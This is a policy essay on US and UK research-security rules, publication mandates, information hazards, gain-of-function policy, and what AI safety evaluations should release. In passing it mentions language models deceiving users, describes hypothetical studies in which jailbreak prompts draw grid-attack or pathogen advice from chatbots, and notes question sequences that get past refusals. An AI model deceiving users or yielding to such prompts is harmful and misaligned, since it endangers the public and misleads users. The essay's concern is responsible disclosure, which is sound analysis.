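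In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) set out to protect research from foreign theft without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* quotes its call for automated security vetting of research proposals and "continuous monitoring of funded research projects". Neither vetting nor monitoring stops anyone from publishing, but monitoring could come close to restricting how researchers work, depending on what agencies do with what they find. The directive is also only a presidential instruction, so any president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

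The evidence behind it is also old. Corson's panel was studying the Soviet Union and laboratory science, where a published idea might be years away from a weapon. In AI, a team can publish code that someone else runs the same afternoon. The directive warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together, and much AI safety research is now done this way. The 1982 finding therefore can't settle the question for AI, though this doesn't show that openness is a mistake.

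### What a grantee must release

NSDD-189 limits what the government can forbid but does not require anyone to publish. Grantees' duties come from their funders' public-access policies, which in the United States follow Nelson's memorandum. It asked every agency that funds research to end the 12-month delay on free access by December 31, 2025. Under the memorandum, peer-reviewed articles from federally funded research should be free in an approved online repository as soon as they are published, and the data behind them should be free at the same time.

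The rule for articles changes little in AI, where researchers often post free drafts online before a journal or conference accepts them. Nelson also let agencies decide whether to include peer-reviewed conference papers, and much AI research is published that way. The rule for data matters more. It defines data as the recorded facts that other scientists would need "to validate and replicate research findings". The definition excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and drafts, and it doesn't mention code.

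Researchers can limit access to data for legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual-property or security reasons, including national security. They can also limit access when the award or an agreement with the data's supplier restricts it. Nelson encouraged partial access where full release is unsafe, for example through a secure data center or by leaving out sensitive variables.

The memorandum instructs agencies, so the binding terms are in each funder's own policy. The table compares NIH, the US Department of Energy, Horizon Europe (the European Union's main research program) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder.

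| Funder | When articles must be free | Data and code | Reasons for withholding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | On publication, for manuscripts accepted since July 1, 2025 | Data by publication or the end of the award, whichever is earlier; code is outside the definition | Ethical, legal or technical factors, such as participants' safety or a law against disclosure |
| Department of Energy | On publication, under its 2023 plan | A plan for managing and sharing data | National, homeland or economic security; privacy; business confidentiality |
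| Horizon Europe | On publication, under an open license | Data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary"; details of any tools needed to validate the results | Legitimate interests, including commercial ones; EU competitive interests; other duties under the grant, including security |
| UKRI | On publication, for articles submitted since April 1, 2022 | A statement of how to get the data, even if no one can | Legal, ethical or commercial constraints |

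NSF's policy is harder to determine. In 2023 it published a plan to drop its own 12-month delay, but in January 2026 it deferred its new guide to grant terms until the White House finished rewriting the rules for all federal grants (NSF, 2026). In the meantime it changes its terms through separate notices, which an AI researcher with an NSF grant has to check.

### Who pays for publication

That rewrite could make publication harder to afford. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed barring grantees from charging publication costs to a federal award unless a statute requires publication or the agency approves the cost in advance. OMB (2026) argued that publishing is not inherently necessary to the goals of most awards and may serve "institutional, professional, or reputational interests". Nelson, by contrast, had asked agencies to allow reasonable publication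 and data costs in all research budgets.

PLOS (2026), a nonprofit open-access publisher, objected that the rule would restrict collaboration and the communication of research. PLOS has a financial interest, since it charges many authors or their institutions for publishing. A grantee can usually satisfy a public-access rule without paying such a fee by putting the accepted manuscript in a free repository. The proposed limit on conferences may matter more to AI researchers, because a conference that accepts a paper usually expects an author to present it. Researchers could use grant money to attend a conference only if the agency had expressly approved it in the terms of the award.

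The proposal would also broaden agencies' power to end an award they decide no longer serves the national interest, and they would need to give only a brief reason. An agency that can't restrict an unwelcome finding under NSDD-189 might still be able to stop paying for the project.

OMB received around 165,000 comments, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). Congress then blocked the rule in a temporary funding law that President Trump signed on September 2. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) gives the votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. These votes are a poor measure of support for the freeze because the same law kept the government open. The block lasts through December 11, and Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reported in November that OMB was still consulting tribal governments before taking final action.

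### How much a duty to publish reveals

Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to write 500 prompts meant to make chatbots explain how to attack a power grid, and finds that 200 of them work on a leading model. The team publishes an article reporting the 40 percent success rate. Under Nelson's memorandum, the article must be free to read as soon as it is published. The prompts and the chatbot's answers probably count as data, because no one could repeat the study without them, but the team can cite security in its data plan and withhold the 200 prompts that worked. It might offer them to other researchers who sign an agreement.

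Taxpayers would know what the team did, who paid and what it found, which is most of the benefit claimed in the civic argument. Other scientists would benefit less, because they could not check whether the answers were really dangerous or only sounded dangerous, and they could not rerun the test on the next model without the team's permission. Scientists who get the prompts under an agreement could do both, so controlled access recovers much of the scientific benefit for people the team trusts.

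Another reason to withhold prompts, besides danger, is that developers may train on a public test set, deliberately or not. Later models will then score well without being any safer. A team can avoid this by publishing only a sample of the questions, but readers then have to trust that the sample is typical.

The exception for supplier agreements could be the widest in AI safety. Companies own the most capable models, and researchers may need a company's permission to study one before release or with its safeguards off. If the company's terms keep the transcripts confidential, the researchers can cite those terms in their data plan, and the public may pay for data that only the company and the team can see. To prevent this, an agency would have to refuse such terms when it made the award, and might then lose access to the model.

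Public-access rules also do little about work that never becomes an article. Nelson asked agencies to develop ways of sharing data that doesn't support a publication, but set no date for releasing it. A team that finds nothing interesting can leave its results unpublished. A laboratory can also announce a result without the figures needed to judge it, as Los Alamos did with its study of beginners making insulin. The rule for articles doesn't normally cover reports by a government testing office such as CAISI either, because they aren't peer-reviewed publications.

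## The case for limiting foreign participation in sensitive research

A team that keeps its most dangerous prompts out of a publication still shares them among its members. Any member can take them abroad, along with unpublished code, failed attempts and practical know-how. People who favor limits on foreign participation therefore think that who joins a sensitive project matters as much as what it publishes.

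Supporters of limits also argue that openness is one-sided when a foreign government can direct its researchers. A US university publishes most of what it learns and admits students from China, while Chinese authorities can decide what their own laboratories share and can ask returning scientists what they saw. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In a June 2026 letter to the energy secretary, Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton wrote that this law binds every Chinese citizen, including those working in US national laboratories (EIN Presswire, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*).

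The argument applies even to loyal Chinese scientists. A loyal scientist could pass a background check, yet Chinese officials could still threaten her parents in Chengdu. Eleven senators made a similar point in January 2026, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. They said that even proper vetting is insufficient because of China's laws and its intimidation of people overseas, and that only a complete ban on Chinese citizens in the laboratories would be reliable. They also doubted that the Energy Department could vet so many people.

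Unclassified work requires no security clearance, so clearances can't control who takes part in it. Under NSDD-189, an agency's main way to restrict a university project is to classify it, which would shut out most of the field. Limiting participation is a middle option that lets the team keep publishing while denying some people access to unpublished material.

According to the Energy Department data that Lee and Cotton cited, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the national laboratories in fiscal 2025 and held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and about 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These figures measure opportunities for theft, not how many people took one, and the same person may appear in several of them.

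### Proven theft and undisclosed affiliations

Courts have confirmed some serious cases of theft and attempted theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received a 20-year sentence in 2022 for plotting to steal jet-engine technology. He had brought a GE Aviation engineer to Nanjing under cover of an invitation to speak at a university there.

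Both men sought company secrets, not university research. The nearest example from public research is in a 2019 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on Chinese talent programs, which pay scientists to work for China or move there. The subcommittee reported that one participant took more than 30,000 files from a US national laboratory without permission before returning to China.

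Most of the well-known university cases instead involve failing to tell a funder about a foreign job or grant. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, in December 2021 of lying about his role in a Chinese talent program and of tax offenses. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. In August 2026 Ohio State University paid $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and NSF projects, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

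Some of these cases failed. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. In 2024, an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a Kansas chemist, because the government had not shown that his false statement mattered to a funding decision.

The cases against Lieber, Chen and Tao belonged to the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases under the program by late 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned researchers' honesty with funders or employers. When it ended the program, the department acknowledged a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently.

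The Pentagon's latest audits also focus mainly on relationships. In August 2026 it ordered 30 universities to review their ties to the 130 Chinese, Russian and Iranian institutions on its "Section 1286" list, named after part of a 2018 defense law. In October it announced more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and involved institutions that weren't on the list. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) draws on two news reports, neither of which breaks down the total. EdexLive's *30 US universities address research-security concerns involving foreign entities* adds that the announcement did not establish that every relationship was unlawful or that any university had knowingly transferred restricted technology.

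An undisclosed affiliation is still a good reason to worry, because a funder can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, and a foreign employer that asks a professor to keep a contract secret probably has a reason. But the 80 ended relationships can't be counted as thefts. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the problem for NSF in 2019 and concluded that its scale was still poorly defined. It recommended treating undisclosed foreign commitments as breaches of research integrity and keeping fundamental research open.

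### From disclosure to exclusion

US policy began with disclosure requirements. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), issued by President Trump in January 2021, required agencies to make applicants for research funding report their jobs, affiliations and sources of support, both foreign and domestic. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research-security program, with training and rules on cybersecurity and foreign travel. The Biden administration accepted the memorandum's premise and wrote the guidance to implement it, according to Mondaq.

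Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, barring people who belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on federally funded research projects. The definition covers arrangements backed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by institutions there, that offer pay or other benefits in return for conduct such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from a US employer. The law protects ordinary scientific contact, so attending an open conference in Beijing or supervising a Chinese student does not count as joining such a program.

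NSF also reviews projects for risk through a process called TRUST, in which it checks researchers' foreign positions, past failures to disclose and possible national security uses of the work. NSF first piloted TRUST on quantum research and planned to extend it to other key technologies. In June 2026, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it*, NSF proposed to drop a provision that let it return proposals unreviewed over credible national security concerns. Such proposals would instead go through TRUST, where NSF and the university could look for ways to reduce the risk.

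A month later, NSF decided that reducing the risk wasn't enough for some partners. Its July 2026 letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced a plan to forbid the use of NSF money for research with organizations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. The lists come from several departments, including Defense, Commerce, Treasury and State. During an award, a project's senior staff would be barred from holding a post at a listed organization or accepting research support from one. They and their university would have to certify compliance when they applied.

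Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns universities about liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements. A university could therefore have to pay if a professor forgets to disclose a visiting post. The ban on collaborating with restricted entities also limits how researchers carry out unclassified work, so under NSDD-189 NSF may have to show which statute it relies on.

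After receiving more than 3,000 comments, NSF published a revised draft on October 28. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological and biomedical societies, welcomed that the draft ties the ban to named lists and protects conferences and exchanges where scientists share information openly and in both directions. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reported on December 4 that other research organizations remained worried that the rules could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

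The Defense Department already forbids using its money for fundamental research that involves collaboration with an institution on the Section 1286 list. Its rule and NSF's plan both depend on a collaborator's employer, while restrictions at the laboratories depend mainly on citizenship.

Since April 2025, a defense law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The Energy Department's other laboratories can still admit them after a review. The GATE Act, which Lee and Cotton introduced in March 2025, had not passed the Senate's energy committee by June 2026. A bill reported in August 2026 would extend the restrictions to all 17 national laboratories and to Cuban citizens, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of American press coverage by the Russian state news agency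 RIA Novosti.

NIST, which houses the government's AI testing office, has also tightened access. In February 2026, House Democrats objected to its reported plans to limit foreign guest researchers' stays to about three years. These researchers work mostly on unclassified measurement science, so such a limit would affect many people who don't work on model evaluations.

Britain screens individuals before they arrive. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign nationals need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can study or do research at postgraduate level in subjects with possible military uses, including parts of computing. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States and several other allies are exempt. In September 2026 Britain also ordered universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute, which British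 security services believe is a front for espionage, a claim Beijing denied.

### Which rules reach an AI safety grant

| Rule | What brings it into play | Effect on a US university's AI safety project |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-33 disclosure | Federal research money | Senior researchers report all their posts and funding |
| Malign talent program ban | Federal research money | Members of such programs can't take part |
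| NSF's TRUST review | An NSF proposal in a covered field | Possible extra conditions |
| NSF's restricted-entity ban | NSF money, once the ban takes effect | No joint work with listed organizations or their employees |
| Section 1286 rule | Defense Department money | No joint work with listed institutions |
| Energy Department access rules | Work at a national laboratory | Some team members may be kept out |
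| NIST access rules | Work as a guest at NIST | Foreign members may face limits |
| UK approval scheme | Study or research in Britain | None, unless a member goes to Britain |

Suppose a professor with an NSF grant studies why language models deceive their users. She can hire a Chinese doctoral student, since none of the NSF rules in the table depends on nationality. Under NSF's plan, she could not use the grant to work with a colleague at Nanjing University, which is one of the listed institutions according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*. She could use it to work with a colleague at Tsinghua University, which was not on the lists in July 2026, according to *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The government-wide grant rule that Congress has blocked through December 11 would forbid both collaborations.

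NSF's ban would thus depend on where her colleagues work, regardless of what they would see. It would exclude a colleague at Nanjing who wanted only to reanalyze published data, while a colleague at Tsinghua could see the unpublished prompts unless another rule, such as export control, prevented it.

If a foundation paid for the same project, none of the US funding rules would apply to it directly. But if the professor also had a federal grant, she would have to report the foundation's money as part of her total support. The British scheme applies no matter who pays, because the government ties it to permission to enter or stay in the UK.

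Officials can also apply a rule more broadly than its text. NIH requires approval for a "foreign component", which it defines as significant scientific work outside the United States. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, reports complaints that NIH had begun to flag any paper with a co-author at a foreign institution, even when the whole team had worked in the United States. Some grantees said NIH had asked them to remove such papers from their progress reports. Researchers in the United States had foreign co-authors on 40 percent of their articles in 2022, so this broader interpretation would affect a lot of ordinary research.

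### What the restrictions cost

Yu Xie and co-authors surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. About 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants said they would now avoid applying for them.

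These striking numbers come from people who chose to respond to the survey near the end of the China Initiative, and worried people may have been more willing to respond. Many more people also think about leaving than actually leave.

In 2018, NIH began asking universities about researchers it suspected of hiding foreign ties. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and co-authors, uses the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compares US-based scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, before and after the investigations began. The China group's output fell relative to the other group's, particularly when the study gave more weight to influential papers. The drop was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators.

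The comparison removes trends that affected everyone with foreign partners. It can't fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of other events that disrupted work with China more after 2018, such as the trade dispute and China's long border closure during the pandemic.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn and co-authors, 2024) examines the wider effect of tension between the United States and China. It uses career histories and publication data to compare changes among ethnically Chinese people with changes among others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend a US doctoral program, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterward. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent. Chinese scientists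 also cited American work less, but the average productivity of researchers in China did not fall measurably.

That last result is only weak evidence against the view that distance from American science will slow China down, because a country can cite fewer American papers without losing access to American laboratories. Most of the period also came before the rules described here, so these percentages can't be used to predict the effect of NSF's ban.

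In AI, departures have been less common than the survey might suggest. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions. This is reassuring about established researchers, but the sample excludes students who never came, the group in which Flynn's team found the largest change.

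A new ban may do little further harm where cooperation has already ended. Several scholars at listed Chinese universities told Global Times, a state newspaper, that work with American institutions had largely stopped in the years since earlier listings. A ban may do more harm in AI safety, where China has many capable researchers and both countries would benefit if a Chinese developer adopted a better method of detecting deception.

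The US government also wants foreign talent. Graham (2026) reports in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the White House promised in its August 2026 science strategy to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. A year earlier, the administration had complained in its National Security Strategy that global talent undercuts American workers.

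### Weighing lost research against prevented theft

Supporters of limits can fairly reply that these studies measure lost papers, careers and collaborations, but not the thefts that limits prevented. Those thefts are hard to detect because the person who would have copied the files never had access to them. A 2 to 6 percent fall in output might be worth accepting if it prevented one loss on the scale of a major weapons program.

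But the same reply could justify almost any restriction unless someone estimates the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a program loses 20 researcher-years of work each year because of a limit, and that a serious theft would do as much damage as losing 1,000 researcher-years. The limit is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by more than two percentage points. Both sides could dispute these numbers, but they would then be debating the same question.

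An agency could pick a few hundred grants at random, check each for undisclosed foreign affiliations, and investigate whether anyone had passed on unpublished material. It could then publish the totals without naming anyone. This would give a rate for hidden ties and a separate, probably much lower, rate for actual transfers. The Pentagon's 80 terminations can't be used to estimate how common hidden ties are across American universities, because the Pentagon hasn't explained how it chose the 30 it audited.

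The government has also added foreign institutions to its lists at different times, so researchers could compare each institution's progress before and after listing with that of similar unlisted institutions. If listed institutions fell behind in fields where they had relied on American partners, the restrictions would have had some effect on foreign capabilities. If they kept pace while their former American partners published less, the case for the lists would be much weaker. Flynn's team came closest to this kind of test, but they studied whole countries rather than individual institutions.

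For AI safety, it would also help to know what each kind of participant can access. Someone who handles the weights of an unreleased model, or a collection of working attacks on it, has far more worth stealing than a visiting student who analyzes published transcripts. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for a published, risk-based system for vetting foreign staff, after a short-lived export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees' access to two models. A presidential memorandum that month had already listed personnel vetting among the ways security agencies could help AI companies.

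Vetting of this kind doesn't address the senators' point that a government can pressure an honest person after she passes the vetting, but technical limits partly do. If a project keeps model weights on a machine that nobody can copy from, and records who opens which files, a researcher under pressure has less to hand over. Those limits also protect against American staff who sell secrets, whom a nationality rule wouldn't exclude.

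## The case for withholding hazardous results that are not classified

Most dangerous findings in biology and AI are unclassified, and under NSDD-189 an agency can't simply order the university researchers it funds to keep them secret. Supporters of withholding want researchers to hold back voluntarily when a result would help attackers much more than defenders. They would usually publish a study's conclusions but withhold the harmful details, or share those details only with people who have a good reason to see them.

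### Kinds of information hazard

Much of the vocabulary for this position comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help. Showing that something is possible can be enough, because a rival then knows that the effort may succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that is already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and a warning about the most effective ones saves them the search.

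Attention hazards are a problem for AI safety research because its purpose is largely to find the worst weaknesses. If researchers report that one chatbot gives unusually good advice on a certain family of viruses, a malicious reader learns which chatbot to ask and what to ask about, even if the report contains no recipe.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire by drawing attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His catalogue of information hazards can help a researcher notice a hazard but not decide whether to publish, because he did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits.

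### The unilateralist's curse

A researcher who decides carefully may still make little difference if others can publish the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can act alone. The member most optimistic about the action then decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone is much too optimistic.

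Suppose several teams independently find a prompt that makes a chatbot give dangerous laboratory advice. Publishing it would do more harm than good, so its true value is, say, −1. Each team estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each team then has about a 16 percent chance of publishing and an 84 percent chance of holding back. If there are *N* teams, the chance that at least one publishes is about 1 − 0.84^*N*.

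| Teams able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

No team in this example is selfish or biased toward publishing. The teams could discuss the decision first, but they may not know about each other, and describing the prompt to strangers is itself a disclosure. A funding agency is in a better position because it may see similar proposals from several teams.

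Teams that can't communicate with each other can still reduce the risk of a harmful release by requiring a higher estimated benefit before they publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if there are four teams, and helpful and harmful findings are equally common, each team should publish only if it estimates the finding's value at more than 1. In the example above, this threshold cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50 percent to about 9 percent. A finding with a true value of +1 would still be published about 94 percent of the time.

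The model assumes that the teams' errors are independent. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences probably make similar mistakes, in which case adding teams increases the risk by less than the table suggests. The historical record is also mixed. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. He decided to tell no one, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to judge either decision. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their admission that past experience doesn't clearly favor conformity.

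The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. Suppose a funder, a university, an AI developer, a security office and a journal can each block a paper whose true value is +1. By the same arithmetic, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. A majority vote among the five would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time, whether the paper was helpful or harmful. So the case for caution doesn't support giving every interested party a veto.

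### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had this argument over two papers on bird flu. The H5N1 virus has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. NIH had funded both projects as ordinary unclassified research. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team sent one to *Nature*.

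In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not require this, because the research was not classified. Officials hoped to give the missing details to scientists and health authorities who needed them, but no system existed for choosing the recipients or sending them the details. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

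The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his methods abroad. He objected that the paper was basic research but applied anyway, and the government granted the license in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court later agreed that Fouchier had needed the license, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed it.

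The board was trying to contain what Bostrom calls a data hazard after the idea was already known. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so other virologists knew that the change was possible. The board's plan also required a system for giving selected people access to the details, and nobody had built one before the manuscripts arrived.

### US policy since H5N1

The government responded by checking research earlier. A 2012 policy required agencies to review their projects for "dual-use research of concern", using a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty, and 2017 guidance added a review for work on potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the Biden administration combined these into one policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292,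 which suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy.

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets that definition if it could cause serious harm to society and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. If a project has the potential to meet the definition, an independent federal body must review it before an agency can fund it. The policy abandons fixed lists of pathogens, so researchers have to judge any biological agent by what their experiment might do to it.

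Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, thinks the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he welcomes this in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. If he is right, the US government would no longer argue with authors over such a paper, because it would not have paid for the experiment.

The policy also covers publication, counting information hazards among the harms that can make research dangerous. A project that goes to the federal review body needs a risk plan, which can include notifying journals before submission and managing how the team shares information. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* stresses that such a plan can't be used to get banned work approved. Researchers must follow the plan as a condition of the award, so the funder can set limits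 on publication before anyone has results. Under NSDD-189, such limits need a basis in statute. The policy cites a 2023 appropriations law among its authorities, but lawyers could dispute whether that law covers publication.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy would discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

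NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept those projects paused until NIH set its own requirements, and gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance. The policy itself gives 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline was either November 17, 2026 or mid-January 2027. The policy acknowledges that stopping such research by all US organizations would take new legislation, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November. But institutions with federal life sciences funding must report their privately funded work of this kind each year.

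AI research gets much lighter treatment. The ban generally doesn't cover purely computational work, even if it involves designing new biological agents, until someone plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor how AI and biology combine. A federally funded team can therefore ask a chatbot thousands of questions about dangerous viruses without triggering the ban, provided the work doesn't involve a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

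### What an AI evaluation can give away

An AI evaluation can lead a model to write correct instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, and those instructions are hazardous whether or not anyone follows them. An evaluation can also reveal how to draw out a capability, for example through a series of innocent-looking questions that gets past a model's refusals. And published test items can end up in a later model's training data, which spoils the test.

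These hazards last for different lengths of time. A developer can fix a weakness in a chatbot that runs on its own servers, so a prompt that exploits the weakness may become harmless after a few weeks. It can't fix copies of a model whose weights it has publicly released. A correct protocol for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

Biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, differ in how much they release. The Virology Capabilities Test published its methods and scores but kept its full set of questions private, sharing it selectively. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, recounts the test's best-known result, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Few readers of that alarming figure could check the questions behind it.

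The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark is a public set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions from which sensitive material was removed before release. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons work but leave out the most dangerous facts. Any laboratory can therefore run the test, but a model's score is only indirect evidence of whether it knows those facts. LAB-Bench, which covers ordinary biology research, has about 80 percent of its questions public and the rest private to detect memorization. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones in training.

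Staged release means publishing in steps and watching for harm between them. OpenAI did this with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, releasing a small version in February and the full one in November. An evaluation team that finds a weakness in a model could publish its headline result first, give the developer time to fix the weakness, and publish the prompts later. Delay gives much less protection when the hazardous result is a biological protocol, because the protocol will still work after the developer has fixed the model.

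Under vetted access, someone checks who is asking for the material and why. The recipient agrees not to pass it on, and may have to work on a secure computer and leave the files there. NIH has long used a similar system for genetic data from human volunteers. A researcher applies, a committee reviews the request, and the researcher's institution accepts the conditions. AI safety funders could borrow much of this, but NIH's system mainly protects the volunteers' privacy, and a committee handling dangerous prompts would also have to consider what the applicant might do with them.

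### A federally funded uplift study

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a project produces. Ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience tried to insert a gene into *E. coli* so that the bacteria made proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. The laboratory's announcement left out this comparison. The researchers acknowledge that ten people are too few for a statistically significant result.

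Suppose a university wins an NIH grant to run a larger version with 100 beginners and a harmless virus. NIH's policies require the university to share the data and make the article free to read. Different rules govern the study's five main outputs.

| Output | What it could give away | Main rule | Reasonable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Which model helps, and with what | NIH's public-access policy | Public |
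| Statistics on each person's progress | Possibly who the participants were | NIH's data-sharing policy and the consent forms | Public, without identifying details |
| Prompts | How to get useful answers | NIH's data-sharing policy, with its ethical, legal and technical exceptions | A harmless sample in public, the rest under vetted access |
| Transcripts | Dangerous advice and personal information | The same policy, the consent forms and the AI company's terms | Vetted access |
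| Laboratory protocol | Little, because the virus is harmless | The journal's rules on methods; the 2026 biology policy if the virus were dangerous | Public |

Even though the virus is harmless, the 2026 policy requires the lead researcher to state in writing that the laboratory work isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. This could take some thought, because the DNA added at Los Alamos also made the bacteria resistant to the antibiotic ampicillin, and resistance to a useful drug is among the policy's seven outcomes. Researchers routinely add such resistance so that the antibiotic kills only the cells that didn't take up the DNA. An ordinary laboratory strain should escape the ban because it couldn't cause serious harm to society. The general safety rules for such work may change too. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its guidelines on engineered DNA to all biohazards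 while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

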